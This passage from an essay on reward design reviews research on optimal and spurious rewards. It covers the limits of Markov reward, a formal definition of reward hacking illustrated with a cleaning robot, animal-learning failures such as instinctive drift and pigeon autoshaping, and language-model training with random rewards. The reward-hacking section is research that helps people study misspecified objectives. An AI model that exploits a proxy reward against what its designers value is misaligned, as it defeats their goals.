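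Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a much starker case in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, and the bird cannot see it until it is on the same square. The bird plans its moves with a model it learns from experience, but the model does not track where the bird has just been, so it keeps predicting food where the bird found food before. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

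With a reward of 1 for each worm, which is exactly this objective, the bird got stuck and ate 1.1 worms on average. With no reward, it moved at random and ate 60.5. The best reward the search found gave a small weight to eating (0.147) and a large one to doing things the bird had not done recently (0.989), and the bird ate 408.7 worms. Potential-based shaping could not have helped the bird that was rewarded only for eating, because that bird was already following the best policy according to its faulty model, and a potential would have left that policy in place.

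Using the optimal reward can never work worse than using the designer's objective as the reward, because the objective is one of the candidates. It works better only if something limits the learner, such as a short life or a poor model. Singh and colleagues accept that rewarding fitness directly would work if the environment were stable, the agent had enough time, and its algorithm and state description guaranteed convergence.

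These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a reward must state the goal, but they don't show that a rough reward is good enough. The useful range of thirst penalties was narrow, and the researchers found it by trying thousands of functions and scoring each by an exact count. They needed that precise measure of success even though it made a bad reward. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis later looked for ways to improve the reward using experience from the learner's lifetime, which is closer to what an animal trainer does.

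### Tasks that no reward function expresses

A designer may want something that no reward function captures. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no suitable reward function.

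One of their examples has the following structure. Suppose a learner visits two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to use a different colour in each room and does not care which goes where. Because each press earns its reward separately, the returns *V* must satisfy

$$V(\text{red, blue}) + V(\text{blue, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{blue, blue})$$

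If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. That is impossible, so no such reward function exists. The same problem arises if a designer wants a learner on a grid to pick any direction and keep going that way.

The result applies to rewards that depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier. It also assumes a finite environment, policies with no randomness, and a designer who judges a policy by its return from the starting state. Letting the reward depend on the past solves the button problem, since the designer can give a reward of 1 for every press that differs in colour from the previous one. An animal trainer who remembers what the dog just did can do the same. Using several reward signals at once also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov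 Reward* (2023) proves that such signals can pick out any set of non-random policies. In the button game, one signal could count red presses and another blue ones, with a minimum for each.

The theorem is less of a problem for someone who only wants to teach an acceptable policy. The designer of the button game can choose red followed by blue and reward only those presses. In general, a reward of 1 for doing what a chosen policy would do, and 0 for anything else, makes that policy the best one. Only policies that differ from it in states the learner never reaches can tie with it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of Abel's counterexamples depends on such a state. A trainer can usually ignore the difference, unless somebody later puts the learner in that state.

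It is much harder to write a reward that captures everything a designer thinks about every policy. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets may not much resemble the tasks people care about, so these results don't show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

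Another result favours the specification view. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists and reports when none does. They tried it on a standard grid with a goal and a fire, where the learner slips sideways 35% of the time. Their designer accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. A Q-learning program quickly learned one of them from the reward the algorithm produced. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from those the designer accepted. The usual reward was a slightly inaccurate statement of what this designer wanted, even though it looks like a plain statement of the task.

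The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and of the acceptable policies, and a designer who has both already knows how to do the task. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so a reward that captures the task exactly in one environment may not do so in another.

### When two rewards conflict

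If the exact reward is unavailable, a designer might hope to find a simpler one that never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate when this is possible. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

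$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

That is, switching from one policy to the other improves the score under one reward and worsens it under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the robot's reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. But a reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe. Whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set has at least one more of the two counted rooms, so the owner values that set at least as much, even if it lacks the kitchen.

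A small change in what the owner wants can make this kind of simplification hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while the owner prefers the kitchen.

These comparisons assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it could also choose at random. In the earlier example, the owner values each room at 1 and the reward counts only the attic and bedroom. One robot always cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first robot earns more reward on average, 1 versus 0.9, but the owner prefers the second, which provides an average value of 1.9 versus 1.

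Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any two reward functions are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, the only exceptions are pairs that rank every policy in the same order and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes a finite environment in which the learner can reach every state, and rewards that do not depend on history. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and outside the two exceptions, some small change in these frequencies has this effect. The result also holds among only the policies that come close to the highest return, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small changes.

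A finite set of policies, such as all the non-random ones, leaves more room for error. If at least two of the policies behave differently, then for every reward function there is another that is unhackable with it, ranks the policies differently and still distinguishes between some of them. This second function may not be simpler or easier to write.

The theorem about all policies is probably the strongest mathematical support for the specification view. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable with respect to a reward that captures everything people value. A designer who wants a guarantee for every possible policy therefore needs a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

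A hackable reward may still do no harm in training. Suppose the cleaning robot learns by REINFORCE and decides about each room separately. A reward for the attic and bedroom makes it clean those rooms more often and, on average, has no effect on the kitchen, so each expected update leaves the owner better off. But if the robot has time to clean only the attic or the other two rooms, a reward for the attic alone can train a robot that was cleaning two rooms to clean one.

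Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. It treats a policy that scores badly on the reward but benefits the owner greatly as a sign of trouble, even when the agent would not find that policy by accident, as with a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. They also cite an experimental study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

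Their practical advice is close to Turner's view. They suggest using learned reward functions as aids to training a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before anyone uses it. They also propose weighting each conflict between two rewards by how likely it is to arise during training, which would require knowing where the learner starts and how it changes.

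## Checking what the learner is disposed to do: evidence from animals

The theorems about reward functions treat actions as interchangeable. If two actions swap rewards, they also swap places in the best policy, and a learning algorithm that starts with no preference between them learns either one equally easily. Many psychologists once thought much the same of animals. A Macmillan textbook quotes Gregory Kimble, who wrote in 1956 that "just about any activity of which the organism is capable can be conditioned", and that it can be conditioned to any stimulus the animal can perceive. Over the next two decades, several researchers rewarded or punished animals by simple, correctly applied rules and found that the animals learned some things easily and others hardly at all from the same consequence.

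### Coins, capsules and a dancing chicken

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Arkansas that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they reported that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and then described some of their failures.

The Brelands trained a tame raccoon to earn food by picking up coins and dropping them into a metal box. It quickly learned to pick up a single coin. Once the Brelands introduced the box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they asked for two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. None of this earned any food, but the rubbing got worse over time, and the Brelands abandoned their planned display of a raccoon saving money.

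Pigs had a similar job, carrying large wooden coins several feet to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each helping of food. A pig would start briskly, but over weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and root at it again. This happened with pig after pig. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it did not get enough to eat. Hungrier pigs did this more, which counted against the Brelands' idea that the pig might not be hungry enough.

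The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. They argued that when an animal has a strong instinctive behaviour close to what it has learned, the learned behaviour drifts towards the instinctive one, even if this delays or prevents the food. Pigs root for food, and a raccoon's rubbing can take the shell off a crayfish. Rooting and rubbing are harder work than letting go of a coin, so laziness does not explain the drift. The animals were not exploiting a loophole in the rule either, because the fastest way to get food was to do exactly what the Brelands wanted.

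Small changes in the situation could also bring out the unwanted behaviour. Chickens earned food by pecking a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. Most learned this easily, but about 20% began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. This almost always started only after the birds had learned to peck stationary capsules and the capsules then came rolling down the slide. Other chickens reliably pulled a loop to swing a toy baseball bat until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. The birds then chased the ball all over the field. They had never been able to reach the ball before, so no reward could have taught them to chase it.

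In another case, the Brelands changed the target behaviour instead. They wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds scratched vigorously at it while they waited, so the Brelands added a tune and exhibited a dancing chicken. The feeder required only 15 seconds of weight on the platform, yet a bird might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day. A trainer who had wanted a dance from the start would have got a very good one with this reward function, even though it left out the scratching entirely.

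The 6,000 successes are an obvious objection to any claim that instinct defeats reward, but the success rate partly reflects how well the Brelands chose their tricks. As the University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences* points out, the tricks were seldom new to the animals. A duck that "played the guitar" was dabbling across the strings as it would for food. The overall failure rate also cannot be calculated from the Brelands' paper, which gives a handful of examples picked "more or less at random" from a great many. The paper shows that drift happens, and can happen repeatedly in one species, but not how common it is.

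### Pigeons that peck away their food

Experiments on pigeons isolated the problem much better. In 1968, Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit up a small disc on the wall, called a key, for a few seconds, then gave a pigeon grain regardless of what it had done. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reports that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists call this autoshaping, because no trainer has to shape the peck.

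Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) also note in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that pigeons come to peck reliably in less time under this procedure than when only pecks earn food. A rule that doesn't mention pecking therefore works better for teaching it, at least at first, than one that specifies it exactly.

In 1969, David and Harriet Williams then reversed the consequence of pecking. The key lit up for six seconds and grain followed only if the pigeon had not pecked it, so the best policy was to leave the key alone. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the beginning still started pecking, and nine kept it up. Pecking had never earned these birds food on the lit trials, so an accidental reward could not explain it. Other pigeons had first earned food by pecking, and they pecked only slightly less over more than 1,000 trials after the rule changed.

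The pigeons did respond to the consequences of pecking, but they could learn where to peck much more easily than they could learn not to peck. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that one bird collected more than 90% of the available food. In a further experiment, the key that cancelled the food when pecked lit up at the same time as a second key, which had no effect. The pigeons mostly pecked the second key, and when the Williamses swapped the two keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched.

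The pigeons may have kept pecking because they were getting a reward that nobody had intended. A peck turned off the light, and on trials without a peck the light went off just as the food arrived, so darkness might have become rewarding. Schwartz tested this with four pigeons in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972). He left the key lit until the feeder closed, so that the light now went off when the food ended. For two of the birds, pecking did not turn the light off early either. The four pigeons still pecked on 47% to 66% of trials, and even the lowest of these rates was higher than those of 10 of the 13 birds in the Williamses' procedure.

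Later results were less clear. In one experiment, seven of 12 pigeons never took up pecking when it lost them food. Four of the five that did peck then faced a version in which a peck could not immediately turn off the light, and three of them stopped, as the darkness explanation predicts. Federico Sanabria and colleagues also found much less pecking than the Williamses had. So only some pigeons keep pecking when it loses them a lot of food, and the details of the procedure probably matter.

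### A model of the stubborn pigeon

Dayan and colleagues showed what would have to be added to a standard reinforcement learning program to make it behave like these birds. Their program learns a value *q* for each action, which settles at 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking. It also learns *v*, the average amount of food it gets when the key lights up. They then add a built-in pull towards pecking that grows with *v*. The probability of holding back is

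$$p = \sigma\Big(\mu\big[(1-\omega)(q_{\text{hold}} - q_{\text{peck}}) - \omega v\big]\Big)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, μ sets how strongly the program favours the action that looks better, and ω is the weight of the built-in pull towards pecking. With μ = 5 and no pull, the program learns to hold back 99% of the time. It still holds back about 95% of the time with ω = 0.2, but only about 38% with ω = 0.8. The learned values are correct in all three cases. The program holds back less when ω is larger because holding back brings food, food raises *v*, and a higher *v* strengthens the pull towards pecking.

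In this model, a bigger reward can make behaviour worse. Doubling the amount of food has the same effect as doubling μ, and at ω = 0.8 it reduces holding back from about 38% to 34%. Below ω = 2/3, more food improves behaviour. The Brelands' pigs also got worse as they became hungrier, although a pig with a coin is a more complicated case than this model covers.

Lesaint and colleagues use a related model to explain why the experiments disagree. It combines a system that plans ahead with one that is drawn to whatever has predicted food. They turned simulated pigeons that kept pecking into pigeons that soon stopped, mainly by cutting the weight on the second system from 0.9 to 0.2. They also changed one starting value to reflect a difference in earlier training. They set the model's parameters by hand to match the results, and they did not model the differences between the two procedures. Differences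 between individual pigeons could therefore explain the conflict, but the simulation cannot establish that they do.

### Actions and cues that respond selectively

In experiments published in 1975, Sara Shettleworth tested whether food could strengthen ordinary actions that have less to do with eating than a pigeon's pecking does. She gave hungry hamsters food for performing one of several actions. Digging, rearing up on the hind legs and scrabbling at the wall increased. Face washing, scratching with a hind leg and scent marking changed little or not at all.

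Hunger and unfamiliar surroundings both make hamsters groom less, so the earlier conditions may have put face washing at a disadvantage. In *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, Shettleworth (1978) therefore tested well-fed hamsters in their own cages. Four could earn sunflower seeds by rearing, four by scrabbling and four by washing their faces. At first, about one second of the action earned a seed, and a hamster that collected 50 seeds in a 20-minute session moved on to a harder requirement. The hamsters rewarded for rearing or scrabbling routinely collected 90 to 100 seeds or more, except for one scrabbler that lost interest and went to sleep. After nine sessions, three of the four face washers were still on the one-second requirement. When the reward was strips of nest paper, rearing and scrabbling usually earned 50 or more strips a session, while face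 washing earned fewer than five.

The hamsters' initial rates of these behaviours do not explain the difference. In the seed experiment, face washing and scrabbling started at similar rates. Shettleworth also sprayed five hamsters with water, which made them wash much more, but a paper reward still did not increase their washing. These results are a problem for a simple version of the repertoire view. In the three-action model of REINFORCE, two actions with the same probability and the same reward get the same expected update. For hamsters, a trainer would also need to know how readily each action responds to the reward.

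The hamsters rewarded with seeds for washing their faces did learn something. They got better at stopping to collect the seeds, and most came to make many washing movements next to the feeder that were too brief to earn a seed by themselves. Shettleworth thinks expecting food may have interrupted the washing. In the early sessions, these hamsters were also slow to stop and fetch their seeds, so they got the reward later than the other groups did. Punishment affected face washing more than rearing, so face washing does respond to some consequences.

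The psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling found a similar selectivity in what rats learn to avoid. In their 1966 experiment, rats drank sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise. Some then got an electric shock and others became ill, for example from X-rays. Garcia (1981) recalls that the shocked rats later avoided water that came with the light and noise but not sweet water, while the sick rats did the opposite. Garcia and his co-workers repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and again the rats associated shock with size and illness with taste.

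The crossed result rules out the easiest explanations, because the rats could evidently taste the water and see the light, and both punishments were strong enough to teach them something. But Michael Domjan explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the original experiment lacked important controls. For instance, illness might make a rat wary of tastes in general, even if the rat hasn't learned that this taste came before the illness. Domjan's laboratory later addressed the missing controls. Other work showed that rats can learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes hours later, so the trainer's usual rule of giving prompt feedback does not apply to every kind of learning.

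### Why one consequence teaches some things and not others

In 1970, Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has *prepared* animals to learn some connections very quickly. They need more practice to learn others, and can barely learn some at all. This fits the rats, since poison usually has a taste and rarely comes with a flashing light. But if the only evidence that a connection is prepared is that animals learn it quickly, calling it prepared only renames the result. Predicting which connections will be easy requires an independent reason, such as how the species feeds. Seligman's proposal fits the hamsters less well, because those rewarded with seeds seem to have connected washing with food but still did not wash much more.

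Robert Bolles argued in the same year that a frightened animal falls back on a few *species-specific defence reactions*, such as fleeing, freezing or fighting, and that it quickly learns to avoid danger only if the trainer requires one of these. Rats soon learn to run away from a place where they get shocks, but they struggle to learn to press a lever to prevent one. Schwartz found a similar result with pigeons in *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973). One key colour meant that food was coming and another meant a shock, and pecking the key cancelled whichever was due. The birds pecked when food was due, and so lost it, but they didn't peck to prevent the shocks.

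Shettleworth considered whether hamsters have a corresponding set of food-seeking actions. In the 1975 experiments, the actions that food strengthened also became more common when the animals were hungry. But the well-fed hamsters showed the same pattern, and giving them free seeds did not noticeably change how often they reared, scrabbled or washed. An observer could not have predicted from the hamsters' reactions to free seeds which of the three actions seeds would train, and would have had to try rewarding each one.

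The most convincing explanation for what the pigeons, raccoons and pigs did is that animals respond to a signal of food partly as they would to food. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment in which a lever slid into a rat's cage shortly before a reward, which came whether or not the rat touched the lever. Rats licked and gnawed the lever when it signalled food, but sniffed and pawed it when it signalled pleasant brain stimulation. The type of reward affected how the rats behaved, even though the rule for delivering it was the same. A coin that a pig must carry to get fed is also a reliable signal of food. Robert Boakes and his co-workers tested this idea in *A study of misbehavior* (1978) by having rats deliver ball bearings in exchange for food or water. The rats were slower to hand them over for food.

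Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) fit these cases into a more general account modelled on natural selection. One set of principles explains what behaviour an animal produces in a situation before reward has any effect, and another explains how reward eliminates some of that behaviour. They applied the account to both instinctive drift and autoshaping. It is close to the repertoire view, but its usefulness depends on how well the first set of principles predicts which behaviour will appear.

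### How much of the reward the trainer controls

A defender of the specification view could reply that the reward in these experiments was never correct. The Brelands controlled when the pig got food, but not everything it found rewarding. If pigs enjoy rooting, the pig's real reward function included both food and rooting, and the pig may have been scoring quite well on it.

An animal might be acting on a hidden reward, but we can always invent one that makes its behaviour look sensible, because every policy is optimal under some reward function. Such an explanation is useful only if it predicts a new result. The hypothesis that pigeons pecked to darken the key did make a new prediction, and the evidence on it is mixed.

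Lewon and Domjan make a better argument. A trainer who rewards an action always does so in the presence of something the animal can see, hear or feel, so the animal can also learn that this stimulus predicts food. The Williamses' procedure shows that an animal can learn this even when its action isn't rewarded. Lewon and Domjan think no experiment could reward an action without also pairing some stimulus with the reward. Because the Brelands gave the pig food in exchange for coins, they could hardly avoid teaching it that coins predict food.

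The rule for delivering food was correct, but the food had two effects and the rule covered only one of them, so it is somewhat misleading to say that the reward was correct and the animal failed to learn from it. A more exact rule would not have removed the other effect, but putting back a cage, giving the pigeon something harmless to peck or choosing a different trick helped.

The Brelands concluded that nobody can adequately predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and way of life. They made their living from conditioning and said explicitly that they were not disparaging it, but some behaviour analysts still reacted badly. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey interprets misbehavior of organisms*, Marian Breland recalls that critics thought the couple were abandoning behaviour analysis, and that B. F. Skinner, who founded the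 field, thought so too at first.

### Which of this applies to artificial learners

Much of the animal evidence does not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning programs, where the reward does not also trigger behaviour such as chewing. If a REINFORCE learner faced the pigeons' problem, holding back would earn 1 and pecking would earn 0, so the expected updates would always favour holding back. Dayan and colleagues had to add the pull towards pecking themselves. The basic theory does not predict the pig's decline either. With a fixed task, a correct reward and small, exact gradient steps, average reward does not fall for weeks. A programmer who saw that happen would have good reason to suspect noisy updates, a changed environment or a bug.

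Artificial learners, like animals, have tendencies that the current reward did not create. These tendencies come from the program's design, its starting weights and any earlier training. As in the A/B/C example, the reward can only act on the behaviour these tendencies produce.

Neural networks may also have a counterpart to the hamsters' face washing. The simple model of REINFORCE keeps a separate score for each action, but in a network, different actions share many of the same weights, so an update that makes one action more likely can make others more or less likely too. Two behaviours that are equally common at the start could therefore respond quite differently to the same reward, for reasons unrelated to instinct. Counting how often a network already produces a behaviour would then be a useful check before training, but a short trial with the actual reward would be a better one.

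## Checking what the learner can already do: training with wrong or random rewards

A trial with the correct reward can't show how much the reward taught the learner and how much the learner was already close to doing. To find out, researchers have trained learners with rewards that are uninformative or misleading about the task. Sometimes the learners still got better at it.

### Learning from recordings with the wrong rewards

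In *offline* reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything itself. Each recorded step gives the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the rewards. They set every reward to zero, replaced each one with a random number between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms and dozens of sets of recordings.

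In one task, a simulated robot has to hop forward as fast as it can without falling over. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the recordings, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward. The policies trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright for longer, even when every reward was zero and staying upright earned them nothing.

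Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world that contains a key and some lava. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. Most of the recorded behaviour is poor. A recording stops early if the agent touches the lava, and an agent that wanders eventually reaches a time limit, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there for ever. A program that copies the recorded actions fails at this task, but an offline algorithm solves it with any of the wrong rewards because it is *pessimistic*, meaning it gives low values to actions with few recordings and the lowest values to anything with none.

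Suppose, for example, that the learner plans ten steps ahead and assumes a reward of −1 for every step it has no data about. In one recording, the agent hits the lava on the third step and the recording ends. In another, the agent reaches the key and stays there.

| Rewards in the recordings | Estimated return, lava | Estimated return, key |
|---|---|---|
| True | −1 − 7 = −8 | 1 |
| All zero | 0 − 7 = −7 | 0 |
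| Random, averaging 0.5 | 1.5 − 7 = −5.5 | 5 |
| Sign reversed | 1 − 7 = −6 | −1 |

The key has the higher estimate in every row, even when the agent loses a point for touching it, because seven steps of data are missing after the lava. Pessimism would not help if the recordings had stopped at the key and continued after the lava. It helps only when the data already favours good behaviour, which it does here because somebody chose to stop the recordings when things went wrong.

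The effect weakens when the data doesn't lean this way. In another of the simulated running tasks, every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs. Training with wrong rewards there mostly worked no better than plain imitation. The correct reward also mattered more when the recordings came from many different policies, because a learner could then stay close to the data and still behave badly, so collecting more varied data can make an offline learner more dependent on its reward. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can get close to the best policy if either the reward is correct or the data leans strongly enough towards good behaviour. They also warn that if the data leans the wrong way, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

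None of this carries over to a learner that explores. In the grid world with reversed rewards, such a learner would sooner or later touch the lava, receive +1 and learn to go back, since no gaps in the data would deter it. With all rewards at zero, a REINFORCE learner would not change. The offline learners did well because they got information about the task from the data rather than the rewards. For example, stopping the recording when the robot fell over put a good part of the task into the data.

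### Coin flips and mathematics

Experiments in 2025 showed that a meaningless reward can sometimes be useful for training language models. This was unexpected because language models explore, in the sense that they train on answers they generate themselves, and a meaningless reward should not help them learn from those answers.

Developers often train language models with a *verifier*, a program that gives a final answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the verifier with various bad substitutes. Their main test case was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, before this training. Training on correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage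 points, while training on rewards assigned by coin flip raised it by 21.4.

Rewarding any answer that appeared in the required box, right or wrong, added 13.8 points. Training on questions that the model usually got wrong, and rewarding only its usual wrong answer, added 24.1 points. The researchers suspect that many of those wrong answers were close to the right ones and that the model reached them through mostly sound reasoning.

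The coin-flip rewards are the hardest to explain. With a fair coin, every answer has an expected reward of 0.5, which is also the average, so the expected push in REINFORCE is zero. GRPO, the algorithm used here, compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If four answers receive 1, 0, 1 and 0, it pushes two up and two down by equal amounts. Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the pushes don't favour correct answers on average.

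Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote its working as Python code, even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. It got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the answers in ordinary prose. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%.

They also sorted the 500 test questions by how the model answered each one before training and after 150 updates. The accuracies before and after were as follows.

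| Before and after training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Code both times | 268 questions, 61% to 58% | 165 questions, 64% to 72% |
| Prose, then code | 142 questions, 24% to 69% | 72 questions, 28% to 78% |
| Code, then prose | 57 questions, 60% to 72% | 160 questions, 58% to 78% |
| Prose both times | 33 questions, 45% to 94% | 103 questions, 28% to 88% |

Training with random rewards and training with correct rewards produced gains of broadly similar size, but changed the model in different ways. With random rewards, the model gained 78 correct answers overall, 64 of them on questions where it switched from prose to code. It got slightly worse on the questions it had been answering in code all along. Correct rewards improved its results in every group of questions and left it using code on fewer than half of them.

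A simple check supports this reading. When the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't explain all of the gains from training, because rewarding the usual wrong answers still helped just as much on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing code.

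Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Its accuracy fell when it trained on the box reward, but rose by 8.9 points when the reward also required an answer without code. So a reward that ignores correctness can help or hurt a model, depending on whether the habit it strengthens makes that model more accurate.

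### Does clipping turn noise into a signal?

A reward decided by coin flip does not favour code over prose, so something else must explain why Qwen's training went in a useful direction. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a safety feature of GRPO that limits how much one batch of answers can change the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word).

Clipping usually takes effect once a token's probability has changed by more than 20%. After a rise of that size, rewards stop pushing the probability up, but penalties can still push it down. After a fall of that size, penalties stop pushing it down, but rewards can still push it up. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect, and it only blocks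 further decreases. With random rewards, clipping can therefore produce a slight average push towards whatever the model was already very likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. But results varied a lot from run to run, and a few unclipped runs did well by chance. The paper's revised version of February 2026 presents clipping as the main explanation for the gains from random rewards.

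Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times and found nearly the opposite. Their Qwen model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the unclipped runs that improved, because the ordinary part averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small but consistent effect from clipping might still add up. Clipping may make gains more likely in some set-ups, but it evidently isn't required.

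### Had the model seen the test?

Another possibility is that the model had already memorized the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly.

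They then made up problems that nobody could have memorised, by stringing together five or ten random arithmetic operations. The answers often had many decimal places, so the model would almost never have earned an all-or-nothing reward, and they used a graded one instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct one. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 8,500 about 0.5. With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and reversing the correct reward quickly ruined the model's performance.

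Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen model does much worse when a question is in the standard chat format, which it had not learned to use. So part of its apparent gain on MATH-500 was just a return to the accuracy it would have had without the format.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network and argues that training on spurious rewards switches it from reasoning to recalling stored answers, with particular layers responsible. Shao and colleagues' own results on a competition for American school students fit this account too. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the model's training data ended, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. (Each paper has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions.)

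Memorised answers probably account for much of the 21.4-point gain, but they are unlikely to explain every gain from random rewards, because such gains have since appeared on newly generated problems too.

### Do stronger models have less to lose?

Chen and colleagues argue that what matters is how good the model already is at the training questions. Suppose it writes *G* answers to a question and *c* of them are correct. A correct reward would push those *c* answers up relative to the rest. Coin flips reward some wrong answers and miss some right ones, and the expected loss of this push is

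$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. Random rewards therefore harm a strong model less. Most of its loss comes from right answers that were not rewarded, rather than from wrong answers that were.

In their experiments, a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 updates of unclipped training with random rewards, before the training broke down. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not show comparable gains. When they switched to harder training questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped improving, but two stronger models still improved.

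These results make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to one family of models. They don't rule out memorisation, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the improved Llama model's teacher had also seen MATH-500 questions. The formula has a limitation too, because it gives the same loss of 1.75 when only two of the 16 answers are right. The loss is simply the total push that a correct reward would have supplied. A smaller loss can explain why a strong model's accuracy stays steadier under random rewards, but not why it would improve.

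### The same coin flips for two learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, held the answers fixed and varied only the learner. They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released many *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. The developers first pretrained the model on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web. In a shorter stage called mid-training, they then added selected, higher-quality text, including worked arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues took the last checkpoint before mid-training and one from 5 billion tokens into it.

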